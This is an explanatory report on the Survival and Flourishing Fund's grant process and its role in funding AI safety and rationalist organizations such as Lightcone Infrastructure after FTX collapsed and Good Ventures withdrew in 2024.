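# AI safety and rationalist organizations funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund after other major funders withdrew

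## The funders, and how the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) collects grant applications, asks a changing panel of outside evaluators to judge them, and recommends gifts that its funders then pay. Most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Many of SFF's grantees work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Several grew out of the rationalist community, a network of people around the website LessWrong who try to reason and decide better. These organizations depend largely on donations, and few donors give them large sums. Between 2022 and 2024, some of them lost one or both of their largest funders while SFF kept giving.

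Whether SFF then became their main funder, as is often claimed, depends on the organization and the year. SFF's published figures are easy to misread.

### Three large funders

Around 2022, most of the large grants for this work came from three funders. The biggest was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), a grantmaker that advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends but can refuse them, as it did in 2024 when it stopped funding rationality community work. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) put Moskovitz's fortune at $6.8 billion, most of which he had pledged to give away.

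The second was the FTX Future Fund, which got most of its money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz both had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to give in the ways that do the most good. The Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the bankruptcy-law association ABI (2023), and by September 1 it reported $160 million in awards. Much of this went to causes other than AI, such as the $10 million Kahn mentions for a universal COVID-19 vaccine.

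FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and the Future Fund's team resigned the same day. Organizations lost the prospect of future grants, which could have reached $1 billion a year under the fund's plan. They also lost money they had already budgeted, since the departing team expected the fund to break many of its commitments. Another Bankman-Fried foundation had promised the news organization ProPublica $5 million in installments. It paid the first in February 2022, but after the crash it put the installments due in April 2023 and April 2024 on hold.

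SFF, the third funder, was much smaller. According to the totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, it distributed about $18 million in its two 2022 rounds. The Future Fund had awarded almost nine times as much in under seven months. SFF's total rose to about $42 million in 2023, including $9.62 million from a separate program called Lightspeed Grants. Even that large increase was far too small to replace the lost funding, so at best SFF could rescue some of the organizations that FTX had left short of money.

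### A fund that mostly advises

SFF began in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on threats to humanity's survival. Tallinn had given BERI the money. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who co-founded BERI, set up SFF with Tallinn's support. Critch had also co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality and worked as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so he belonged to the same small community as many of SFF's later grantees.

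The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund" because its main job is to organize applications and evaluations for donors, who make the gifts. It also has a donor-advised fund, an account at a larger charity from which the account holder recommends donations, and SFF's earliest grants came from that account. Since 2020, most of the money has come directly from Tallinn. Other donors have joined for particular rounds, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb in 2020 and 2021, the Future of Life Institute in 2023, and Moskovitz in 2026. A grant "from SFF" is therefore a recommendation that a named person or foundation has agreed to pay, and SFF warns that a few recommendations may fall through for practical reasons.

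### One round of the S-process

SFF's method for choosing grants is the S-process, short for "simulation process". The details change from round to round, but the outline is stable:

1. Organizations apply. To be sure of consideration, an applicant must first win a small advance, which SFF calls a speculation grant.
2. Tallinn picks the evaluators, or recommenders, who declare any personal or professional ties to applicants. Such a tie leads to recusal: the recommender can answer questions about the applicant but cannot direct money to it.
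3. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, stating how much good every further dollar would do. In an early version of the software three numbers fixed the curve: the value of the first dollar, the sum beyond which more money is useless, and how sharply the line bends in between.
4. The recommenders meet, argue about their largest disagreements and revise their curves.
5. Tallinn draws curves too, stating how far to defer to each recommender. These determine how much money each recommender directs.
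6. The software simulates the allocation. A stand-in for each recommender takes turns placing a small sum wherever that recommender's curves put the highest value, until the money runs out or nothing is left worth funding. Tallinn may make final adjustments before SFF publishes the result.

The whole thing takes six to eight months, by the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own estimate.

In a hypothetical example, Ana and Ben each direct $100,000, and the applicants are a theory institute and a policy group. Ana values the first dollar to the institute at 10 points, and the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. For the policy group, she starts at 5 points and also reaches zero at $200,000. Ben sees no value in funding the institute. For the policy group, he starts at 8 points and falls in a straight line to zero at $80,000.

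Ana's stand-in gives the whole $100,000 to the institute, because even the last dollar is worth at least 5 points there, and the first dollar to the policy group is worth 5. Ben's stand-in gives the policy group $80,000 and stops, so the remaining $20,000 goes back to Tallinn. The institute gets the larger grant, although half the panel saw no value in funding it.

If Ana used to work at the institute, recusal stops Ana from funding it, and it gets nothing. The policy group gets $100,000 from Ana's share and $40,000 from Ben's, for a total of $140,000. If Ana has no such tie, but Tallinn trusts Ana's judgment less and cuts Ana's budget to $30,000, the institute gets $30,000, even though nobody's opinion of its work has changed.

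Real rounds work in much the same way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says the system favors projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", whatever the average opinion. The 2025 round had twelve recommenders. Six worked on a Main Track, three on a Freedom Track concerned with concentrations of power, and three on a Fairness Track concerned with people AI might leave behind. PIBBSS, a research group that studies intelligent behavior in natural and artificial systems, received $1,002,000 through the Freedom Track and only $12,000 through the Main Track, so with a different panel it might have received almost nothing.

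Tallinn's curves for the recommenders matter just as much. SFF had expected the Freedom and Fairness tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million each. The three Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the six on the Main Track. The three Fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million.

In 2024 SFF added a partial counterweight, a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of the other evaluators'. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) calls it a synthetic mean recommender. This evaluator directed $1.69 million that year, under a tenth of the total.

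*Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who served on the panel, explains that recommenders are supposed to apply Tallinn's aims and not their own. Their curves may not accurately capture what they think. *SFF is very suboptimal*, an essay by a recommender in the 2026 round, describes an experienced colleague whose curves at first assigned no value to giving any applicant more than $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of the curves after the essayist objected. SFF had about 200 proposals that year and required each recommender to form an opinion on only 50. It seems safe to read the exact size of a grant as a rough judgment, even where SFF reports it to the nearest thousand dollars.

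### Four kinds of grant

An ordinary recommendation is the sum that results from the steps above. Tallinn usually pays it as general support, which the organization can spend as it sees fit.

In 2025, SFF introduced matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the organization raises money from other donors. The organization chooses how much he pays for each outside dollar, from $0.25 to $4. To collect a full pledge of $100,000, it would have to raise $25,000 at the highest rate or $400,000 at the lowest. Applicants have a reason to accept these terms because the software counts the outside money as part of the good that the pledge does, which raises their evaluation.

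Speculation grants are quick advances on funding from a grant round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 speculators had a combined budget of roughly $20 million in early 2025, and any one of them could approve a grant alone, in principle within a week of the request. SFF later subtracts the advance from the amount recommended in the round. If that amount is smaller than the advance, the organization keeps the difference. Speculators get larger budgets if their choices are rated highly in the next round.

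The Initiative Committee approaches organizations itself instead of taking applications. It began giving in 2024, and its members are Tallinn, Critch, the software engineer Eric Rogstad and a few anonymous voters. The gifts the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists for 2024 total about $16.6 million, including $4 million for the Montreal AI institute Mila.

SFF's announced totals grew from $2.01 million for its round in late 2019 to $19.86 million for the main round of 2024 and $34.33 million in recommendations for 2025. These totals are not quite comparable. The 2024 figure leaves out the Initiative Committee's grants and a $4.1 million round for safeguards built into AI chips, which bring the year's total to about $40.6 million. The 2025 figure includes about $9.7 million that Tallinn would pay only if the grantees raised matching funds, so they could count on closer to $25 million.

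### Reading the grant table

SFF publishes its grants in a single table, with columns for the round, the source of the money, the organization, the amount, the receiving charity and the purpose. Most of what outsiders know about SFF's giving comes from this table, which is easy to misread in several ways.

The receiving charity is often a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and holds money for a project without charitable status. For years Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, received its grants through the Center for Applied Rationality, and the forecasting project AI Impacts received its grants through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Adding up the table by receiving charity would therefore credit both sponsors with money meant for others. Lightcone has since become a fiscal sponsor itself. In 2025 SFF recommended $1,311,000 for Lightcone and another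 $1,197,000 for four projects that used Lightcone as their receiving charity, so counting by receiving charity would nearly double Lightcone's apparent support.

The symbol ‡ marks a matching pledge, so the organization may receive only part of the amount, or none of it. SFF's 2025 announcement gives Lightcone's pledge as $500,000, but the table lists $650,000‡. The difference equals the $150,000 speculation grant that Lightcone had already won, and is probably there because SFF also made some speculation grants in that round subject to matching. A single ‡ also appears in the 2024 rows, beside the two charities that received money for a project called Eisenstat Research Directions. It cannot mean a pledge there, because the matching program did not exist yet. Most likely it marks a grant split between two charities, for which SFF used a different symbol a year later.

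Some amounts reflect one speculator's enthusiasm more than the round's recommendation. For example, the 2024 round recommended $32,000 for a laboratory at the Australian National University that had already received a $480,000 speculation grant, and the table lists $480,000.

The table also leaves out some money entirely. It covers the S-process and the Initiative Committee, but not gifts Tallinn makes outside them. For example, Tallinn asked SFF to include Lightspeed Grants' $9.62 million in the announced total of $21.29 million for the second half of 2023, but the rows for that round add up to only about $11.2 million. The earliest rows, for late 2019, add up to $0.92 million, less than half the announced sum. The table is good evidence that SFF recommended a particular grant, but weaker evidence of how much Tallinn gave an organization in total. An organization missing from a round may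 still have received money from him that year.

### What would make SFF a main funder

An organization's main funder is the largest single source of its donations in a given year. Whether that was SFF depends on the share of the organization's donations that SFF gave, not only on the size of the grant. A $500,000 grant would be half the income of a group that raises $1 million, but only 5% for one that raises $10 million. Assigning grants to years takes some care, because money from a round can arrive well after the date in its name. Some grantees of the 2025 round, for instance, had until September 2026 to raise their matching funds.

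The other half of the test is what else kept the organization going. It may have had savings, income from property, many small donors or an exit grant, which is a last payment from a departing funder meant to give it time to find other support. An organization with several years of reserves can survive losing its largest donor without SFF's help, in which case SFF's continued giving does not explain its survival.

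A small grant can matter a great deal when no other funder would have made it. *SFF is very suboptimal* says that SFF provides a small fraction of total funding, and that Good Ventures is often happy for other AI safety donors to skip the organizations it fully funds and give to good projects it won't support. A grant from Tallinn to a group that Good Ventures already funds in full may mostly save Good Ventures money, but after Good Ventures withdraws, the same grant can determine whether the group keeps its staff.

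## Why Good Ventures stopped paying for rationality community work

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but the crash put pressure on its budget. Projects that had counted on FTX now needed another funder, and Open Philanthropy was the obvious one to ask. Its own resources had also shrunk, partly because Meta's share price had fallen. In November 2022 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky announced a pause on most new longtermist commitments. Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future should be a priority now, and Open Philanthropy used the label for its grants on AI risk, pandemics and the growth of effective altruism. It would still honor existing commitments and make urgent grants during the pause.

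The pause on most new longtermist funding commitments ended after a month or two. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, described how Open Philanthropy set the new standard that replaced it. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, plus some from FTX-linked funders, roughly by how much good each dollar would do. They divided the ranking into tiers and compared the cost of each possible cutoff with what Open Philanthropy could spend per year if its capital had to last 20 to 50 years. About 40% of the past spending met the new standard. Another 30% would qualify only under certain conditions, such as needing little staff time to investigate. Karnofsky's best estimate was that 55% would have qualified overall.

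He did not think the other 45% had been bad grants, and he expected total longtermist spending to hold steady or rise because the number of good proposals was growing. He said the agreement on where to set the bar involved a "heavy dose of intuition". Still, projects that lost funding this way did so because they compared poorly with others on value for money, whereas rationality community work lost its funding in 2024 for a different reason.

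### The announcement of June 2024

Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It had expanded quickly, and each new field took up its leaders' time and energy. For the near future, it wanted to pursue fewer strategies, ones its leaders felt "more bought in" to. The foundation said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It also said it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

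Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), in *Linkpost: An update from Good Ventures*, shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum on June 14 and apologized to the grantees who had lost support. Neither he nor Good Ventures published a list of the sub-causes. Outsiders pieced one together from grantees' accounts and from the long argument in the comments under Berger's post, and the evidence is better for some entries than for others:

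- Rationality community building. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, reported this one, and an Open Philanthropy grantmaker later confirmed that Good Ventures had left the field.
- Wild animals and invertebrates, including farmed shrimp and insects. Rethink Priorities, a research group, lost a funding source that had supported much of its work for the previous 18 months. Moskovitz also discussed insects in the comments.
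- Digital minds, meaning research on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern. Berger described this as an area his staff had wanted to explore and Good Ventures would not pay for, so it was at least partly a refusal to expand.
- Human genetic engineering and reproductive technology. Habryka listed it and another commenter listed "gene editing", but neither funder confirmed it.
- Right-leaning policy work. Habryka listed this too, and another forum user flatly denied a strong version of the claim. Open Philanthropy had earlier paid for immigration work at the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, and for a conservative criminal justice program.

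According to an update of October 1, 2025, Good Ventures had become open to a wider range of proposals in "right-of-center AI policy", which suggests that it had been more restrictive before. It would also consider work on digital minds again, and some speculative research about humanity's long-run future. The update did not mention rationality community building.

### How a grant can fail after staff favor it

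When Good Ventures rules out a field, Open Philanthropy may never formally recommend a promising project in it, because staff have little reason to finish an investigation that cannot lead to a grant. Berger expected a milder effect in other fields, where his staff would need a stronger case for any grant likely to take up much of Good Ventures' attention.

The grantmaker who confirmed Good Ventures' exit worked on the team that tries to bring more people and knowledge into AI safety. This person thought LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, had been "strongly positive" for that purpose, and considered Lightcone a reasonable choice as a top donation for people who shared its goals. But Good Ventures left the field before the team had decided whether to renew Lightcone's funding, or at what level, so there was no approved grant for Moskovitz to cancel. The grantmaker did not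 know what the team would have decided.

The restriction seems to have applied to organizations as well as projects. According to Habryka, several Open Philanthropy staff told him that a group doing a substantial amount of excluded work could lose support for everything else it did. Besides Lightcone, he named two summer programs for gifted students, SPARC and ESPR, and community groups in the Czech Republic. If he is right, a group doing AI safety work, which Good Ventures still wanted to fund, could be ineligible because of its rationalist projects.

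This decision did not cause every lost grant. Open Philanthropy had already made an exit grant to Lightcone in 2023, and its doubts about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research were a separate matter.

### Moskovitz's reasons

Many readers were not satisfied with the official explanation, which was a lack of time. Habryka suspected that it was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna did not value the excluded work and wanted to avoid projects that would harm their reputation or were "weird" in ways that would hurt them.

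Moskovitz replied in the comments that he thought all the excluded fields were valuable, at least in expectation. He at first called the part about reputation and weirdness "basically right", adding that the problem affected effective altruism as well as him and Tuna. He later withdrew this because readers thought he meant only public relations. His concerns also included energy, attention, stress and political influence, all of which he considered scarcer than money.

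He gave insect welfare as an example. After long thought, he was still not convinced that money for insects would do more good than money for chickens, cows or pigs. The sums were small, but the number of areas like this was growing, and each took some of his energy. He wanted a donor who felt strongly about insects to take over. Political giving also caused him stress, including worry about retribution, but he believed in it strongly enough to accept that.

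Moskovitz repeatedly raised the issue of responsibility, and he did not accept that donors could disown the results of money they gave through an intermediary. In 2019 his foundation made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney, in work unrelated to the grant. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed him anyway, and a public clarification helped only a little. Apart from any public blame, he did not want to learn that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed.

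Moskovitz's main complaint about the rationalists concerned what they call decoupling, which many of them practice. It means judging an idea on its own merits, regardless of its author's other beliefs or who and what else is associated with it. He thought this had become "a kind of purity test" that brought in people with fringe opinions as long as they had one correct and unpopular view. One commenter guessed that he meant speakers at Manifest, a prediction-market festival held at Lightcone's venue, and objected that Manifest was hardly more a rationalist event than an effective altruist one. Moskovitz answered that rationalists make room for such people even at events they don't run.

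He had tried a narrower approach, judging grants one at a time, but wrote that it failed because his first impression of a grant did not predict well enough whether he would later regret it. He also did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to leave the choice to its staff. He preferred to give up some good opportunities. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," he wrote, even if supporting it would do more good than harm on average.

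### Habryka's objection

Habryka argued that this was a blacklist and not a shorter list of priorities. Lightcone could not get a grant even though it worked on AI safety, the cause Moskovitz said deserved more of his attention. Habryka asked for Open Philanthropy or Moskovitz to assess Lightcone's effect on AI risk. He thought Good Ventures was ruling out particular methods, associations and conclusions, and that nobody understands AI risk well enough to do that safely. For instance, if digital minds turn out to matter for how people should control AI, a funder that has excluded the subject will find out late.

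Habryka also thought the decision would drive away other donors. In his view, Jaan Tallinn, Jed McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had come to this kind of philanthropy through the work Good Ventures was dropping, including LessWrong, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and research on humanity's distant future. Moskovitz doubted that the three would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy's earlier grants, and thought a different approach might have attracted many more donors. Neither had evidence to settle the question. Moskovitz suggested that Habryka treat the episode as information about how potential supporters react to rationalist ideas, and Habryka agreed that he should change his mind somewhat.

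Other readers questioned whether the decision would protect anyone's reputation. One wrote that most of the previous year's bad press about effective altruism had concerned areas that Good Ventures would keep funding. Another pointed out that new donors might be less careful than Moskovitz about public perception, so spreading the funding among them could lead to more embarrassments. Moskovitz said he belonged to "the 'less is less' school of PR", and that several donors could share the work of deciding, explaining and defending.

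Moskovitz and Habryka came fairly close to agreeing on the facts. Moskovitz conceded that he had needed to use "broad strokes", and Habryka called Moskovitz's account reasonable. By then neither was claiming that Lightcone had failed a cost-effectiveness test. They still disagreed about whether a donor with Moskovitz's influence should stop funding a field for the reasons he gave.

In a podcast introduced in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (Telleen-Lawton, 2025), Habryka argues that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this tightly constrained Open Philanthropy. That would put the change well before the announcement. Moskovitz's comments suggest the change was gradual, since he described deferring to others "for a really long time, until it became too much".

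### What Open Philanthropy's surveys add

Open Philanthropy had tried to measure which organizations helped people into valuable careers. In 2020 it surveyed people who did longtermist work or wanted to, and whom its staff and advisers considered especially promising. Rose (2021) published many of the results in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*. Of the 242 people invited, 217 responded. Each could claim $200 for completing the survey, which usually took two or three hours.

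Respondents rated 34 organizations, publications and discussion forums by how much each had helped or hindered their positive impact on the world. Each answer counted as a number, such as −1 for "slightly hindered" and +3 for "helped". Open Philanthropy's advisers separately weighted each respondent by the expected value of that person's career. They meant one respondent with a weight of 100 to represent as much expected good as two with weights of 50.

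An organization's score was the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the weight of the person who gave it. Suppose a respondent with a weight of 100 says that a website helped, and one with a weight of 20 says that it slightly hindered. The first rating adds 300 points and the second subtracts 20, for a net score of 280. If the website cost $28,000 to run, it cost $100 per weighted impact point.

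Habryka published some of these prices in late 2024, while asking for donations to Lightcone. A lower figure is better.

| Organization | What it does | Dollars per weighted impact point | Price relative to LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Summer program for gifted students | $9 | 0.2 |
| LessWrong | Discussion site | $46 | 1.0 |
| 80,000 Hours | Career advice | $88 | 1.9 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), with the EA Forum | Conferences, community support and a discussion site | $223 | 4.8 |
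| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | Rationality workshops | $273 | 5.9 |

Good Ventures' exit does not follow this ranking. According to Habryka, it made SPARC and LessWrong ineligible for funding, though they were the two cheapest sources of impact in the table. 80,000 Hours and CEA had worse figures, but neither belonged to any sub-cause that commenters listed. CFAR had the worst figure of all, so rationality work appears at both ends of the table, and a donor going only by these figures would have had no reason to drop it as a group.

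That supports Habryka's claim about how the decision was made. The table is much weaker evidence that Lightcone deserved the money, partly because of which organizations it includes. Open Philanthropy chose them partly because their budgets were easy to find, and Habryka left out another organization at its request, saying it had ranked below LessWrong. SPARC's very low cost reflects its reliance on volunteers, whose time the calculation treats as free.

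The choice of respondents matters more. Open Philanthropy and its advisers picked people they already knew and thought well of, then weighted them by their own opinion of each person's career. Rose stressed how uncertain those weights were. The sample was unlikely to include people whom LessWrong had put off AI safety altogether. Respondents could report that something had hindered them, but they had little way to report harm to a cause's reputation, which was one of Moskovitz's worries.

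The figures also measure the average value of past dollars, but a donor needs to know the value of the next one. Volunteers write most of LessWrong, so the site might keep much of its value on a smaller budget. The Open Philanthropy grantmaker thought that returns to extra money fell off roughly three to ten times faster at LessWrong than at many other grantees, but called this "a very made-up number". As a crude check, dividing LessWrong's value per dollar by three would put it behind 80,000 Hours but still ahead of CEA, and dividing it by ten would put it last.

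In a second survey, in 2023, about 350 respondents picked the four influences that had mattered most to them. About 125 chose 80,000 Hours, 40 LessWrong apart from the writing of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and 15 Lightcone's other work. Habryka divided such counts by rough budgets and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for Lightcone, 6.4 for 80,000 Hours and 3.6 for the main effective altruism conferences. He called the calculation an "abuse of numbers" and concluded only that Lightcone was competitive with the best. He left out the construction of Lighthaven, the conference campus that became much of Lightcone's work, so even that conclusion applies only to an earlier Lightcone.

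Open Philanthropy never treated the surveys as a formula for making grants. Rose wrote in *Introduction & Takeaways*, the opening post of the series, that the report contained no updates on grantmaking policy, and Habryka himself described the cost figures as one of many inputs. The figures fit the grantmaker's favorable view of LessWrong, but they can't show that Open Philanthropy would have renewed Lightcone's grant if Good Ventures had allowed it.

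### One funder for a whole field

Berger concluded from the episode that relying so heavily on one funder was "a structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophes. He said more donors would make funding steadier and save Good Ventures some of the time and energy it spent because it was so much larger than other funders. He expected the best remaining opportunities to look more attractive to other donors because his staff could now fund less.

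Cutting these few percent was a small adjustment for Good Ventures, but a group whose whole field was cut could lose its largest donor at once and have few others to turn to. Moskovitz said he had hoped FTX was the start of a wider set of donors, and that he became fixated on the lack of other donors after FTX collapsed.

Habryka blamed Open Philanthropy for part of the shortage. He had spent years on the software behind SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, which he hoped would draw in new donors, and he said that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him and declined to pay for the work. Another commenter thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for tools that mainly helped Tallinn give. Habryka agreed that this was reasonable as far as the money went, but said the discouragement had done more damage. Moskovitz apologized for any part Open Philanthropy had played in discouraging him and accepted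 "a good deal of responsibility" for the time lost.

Several people looked for a way around the problem. One proposed that Good Ventures give a large sum to an independent grantmaker and let it choose the recipients. Moskovitz had once suggested this, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible. Berger said Open Philanthropy would gladly recommend grants in the abandoned fields to other donors. Habryka doubted this would work, because the public would still associate those grants with Moskovitz, and the staff would know it. He thought a major new donor should set up a separate organization. Moskovitz replied that his power over Open Philanthropy came mainly from the lack of other donors, and that he would be happy to leave its board.

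## Lightcone Infrastructure: who paid for LessWrong from 2019 to 2025

Lightcone Infrastructure had grants from all three large funders in 2022. By the middle of 2024 the FTX Future Fund was gone and Good Ventures had ruled Lightcone out. SFF had been Lightcone's main funder in 2021, before the other two began giving it millions, and it gave roughly as much as Open Philanthropy in 2023. By 2025 most of the money came from individuals, so it is only partly true that SFF became the main funder after the other two withdrew.

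### From a website to a campus

Habryka started the LessWrong team in 2017, when the site was failing. The EA Forum's history of LessWrong puts activity in 2015 at a fraction of its earlier peak. The team relaunched the site on new software in late 2017, and activity recovered. In 2021 the team renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure, because LessWrong had become one of several projects.

Lightcone also runs the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss technical AI safety work, and Lighthaven, a conference campus of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley. In 2025 Lightcone built websites for other groups, including the one for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, paid Lightcone about $100,000. This did not cover the salaries of the people who did the work. AI 2027 had more than 9 million views by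 December 2025.

Lighthaven charges for its rooms, but LessWrong is free and carries no advertising. Lightcone Infrastructure estimated in its winter 2024–25 fundraising appeal that ads on 20 million page views a year would bring in about $40,000. The site cost more than $1 million a year, and donors had to cover nearly all of that.

### Grants and large gifts by year

The table lists known grants and large gifts by award year, or by the year in a grant round's name. The SFF column leaves out money that Lightcone only held for other projects.

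| Year | SFF | Open Philanthropy | Other large sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $260,000 | | |
| 2020 | $430,000 | $300,000 in April, and $460,000 at some point before September 2022 | |
| 2021 | $1,935,000 | | |
| 2022 | $1,000,000 | $4,500,000 over two years | FTX Future Fund, at least $2,000,000 |
| 2023 | $2,143,000 | $2,960,000 over two years | Vitalik Buterin, $1,000,000; Jed McCaleb, $1,000,000 |
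| 2024 | $2,433,500, most of it probably for a legal settlement | | Public appeal of winter 2024–25, over $2,100,000 |
| 2025 | $661,000, plus a matching pledge of up to $650,000 | | EA Infrastructure Fund; public appeal from December |

Some of the money in SFF's column came from donors other than Tallinn. According to SFF, Tallinn paid $110,000 of the $430,000 in 2020, SFF's donor-advised fund paid $290,000, and McCaleb paid $30,000. In 2021 the Casey and Family Foundation paid $500,000, about a quarter of that year's total.

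In 2024, SFF's main round gave Lightcone $513,500, and its Initiative Committee added $200,000 for work on safeguards built into AI chips. The committee also gave $1.72 million that SFF describes as general support. This is almost certainly the $1.7 million that Lightcone says it received from Tallinn and Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company behind SFF's software, to help settle a lawsuit by FTX's bankruptcy estate. If so, this grant paid for very little of Lightcone's work that year.

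Tallinn treated most of that money as an advance. Until he has recovered $1.29 million, he expects to pay only half of whatever SFF recommends for Lightcone. SFF's table shows the recommendations before this deduction. For the 2025 matching pledge, it lists $650,000, because Lightcone applied for 25 cents from SFF for each dollar of the first $2.6 million it raised. After the deduction, Lightcone could offer its donors only 12.5 cents per dollar, up to $325,000. Adding up SFF's rows therefore counts some money twice, first as the advance and again as the part of later grants that repays it.

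The Future Fund's total is the least certain. The EA Forum lists $2 million as of July 2022, but the final amount was probably higher. Lightcone says it returned about half of its FTX money, and if the whole $1.7 million went toward that repayment, it originally received at least $3.4 million.

### From $8 million a year to $3 million

Lightcone expanded quickly while money was plentiful. In 2022 and early 2023 it ran shared offices in Berkeley, which at least one training program for AI safety researchers used for free. It bought a hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million turning it into a campus called Lighthaven. Habryka writes that FTX never funded the campus directly but encouraged him to expand aggressively, so he did not plan for it to break even.

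Open Philanthropy was expanding its support at the same time. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* describes the $4.5 million award of September 2022, which covered the offices as well as LessWrong. The award was almost six times as much as its two earlier grants to LessWrong combined.

FTX collapsed two months later. In a 2023 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure described funding as "quite tight" and asked for $3 million to $6 million for the next twelve months. Over that year, by its own account, its annual costs fell from $8 million to $3 million.

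Much of the difference was work that had come to an end. Lightcone had closed the offices, and most of the renovation was behind it. But the two figures may not measure quite the same thing, because the $3 million seems to be what Lightcone needed from donors after counting Lighthaven's income. Its budget at the end of 2024 was:

| Item | Annual amount |
|---|---|
| Six core staff | $1.4 million |
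| Lighthaven upkeep | $1.6 million |
| Lighthaven mortgage | $1.0 million |
| Software and accounting staff | $330,000 |
| Web hosting and subscriptions | $120,000 |
| Total costs | $4.45 million |
| Expected income from Lighthaven | $2.55 million |
| Left for donors to pay | $1.9 million |

A mortgage payment postponed from the previous year added $1 million, bringing the amount Lightcone needed to about $3 million. In 2025 it spent at least $5.3 million, not counting the postponed payment. The organization had shrunk, but by less than the fall from $8 million to $3 million, because paying customers had taken over some of the costs.

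Open Philanthropy withdrew in two stages. The first came in October 2023, when it awarded Lightcone $2.96 million (Good Ventures, *Lightcone Infrastructure*, 2023). Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and the other $370,000 was an exit grant for everything else Lightcone did. At that point, Open Philanthropy was still willing to support the website for another two years.

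The second stage came in June 2024, when Good Ventures made a decision that also ruled out renewing the support for LessWrong. Open Philanthropy lists no exit grant for this support, which was the larger part of the funding. By the end of November 2024, Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank, less than a month's costs, and no longer received any money from Open Philanthropy.

### Who filled the gap

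The first replacements were rich individuals. Buterin and McCaleb gave $1 million each in 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000, and another donor gave $50,000. These gifts totaled $2.15 million, almost exactly what SFF recommended for Lightcone that year.

The staff also bore part of the cost. During the winter 2024–25 appeal, a commenter noticed that the budget came to about $230,000 per core employee and asked whether Lightcone had considered halving salaries. Habryka answered that it already had, on average, for the previous six to eight months. He was taking no salary and had donated about $300,000 at the end of the previous year. He added that the $230,000 included taxes, insurance, food and office space, and that actual salaries were about a quarter lower. He expected to lose staff if the cuts lasted.

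In that appeal, Lightcone asked its users for money. Habryka explained that two of its three big funders no longer supported it and that half of SFF's money would go toward repaying the advance. "Speaking extremely roughly", he wrote, that left a sixth of the funding Lightcone had in 2022. This estimate treats the three funders as equal, but SFF's $1 million was the smallest of their 2022 awards, which totaled at least $7.5 million. Half of SFF's award would have been about a fifteenth of that total. Habryka also wrote that recusals had usually prevented about half of SFF's recommenders from supporting Lightcone.

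Lightcone asked for $3 million. The first million would probably keep it going until May 2025, the second until November, and the third until the end of the year. It offered donors T-shirts, named halls and plaques on benches at Lighthaven. So many people wanted a bench that Lightcone doubled the price to $2,000. One donor started the appeal with $150,000, and another commented that he had given $10 because he didn't have $1,000 to spare.

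The appeal had raised over $2.1 million when it closed on January 19, 2025, and Habryka expected another $100,000 to $200,000. He thought Lightcone would probably have had to close or make very deep cuts if it had raised less than $2 million. The total may include a little institutional money, since Lightcone counted donations from any source toward the goal.

The appeal left Lightcone close to $1 million short of its target. In mid-2025, SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that help the effective altruism movement, gave Lightcone more money, so it could make the postponed mortgage payment without borrowing against a building it owns next door. SFF's help was probably worth more to Lightcone than the amount it gave, because commercial lenders were offering poor terms.

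Lightcone Infrastructure published its 2025 results in a second appeal that December. Lighthaven had cost $3.6 million and earned $3.2 million, so it needed $400,000 from donors. LessWrong and the other projects needed $1.7 million, and the postponed payment was another $1 million. The total was $3.1 million, almost exactly what Lightcone received in donations that year.

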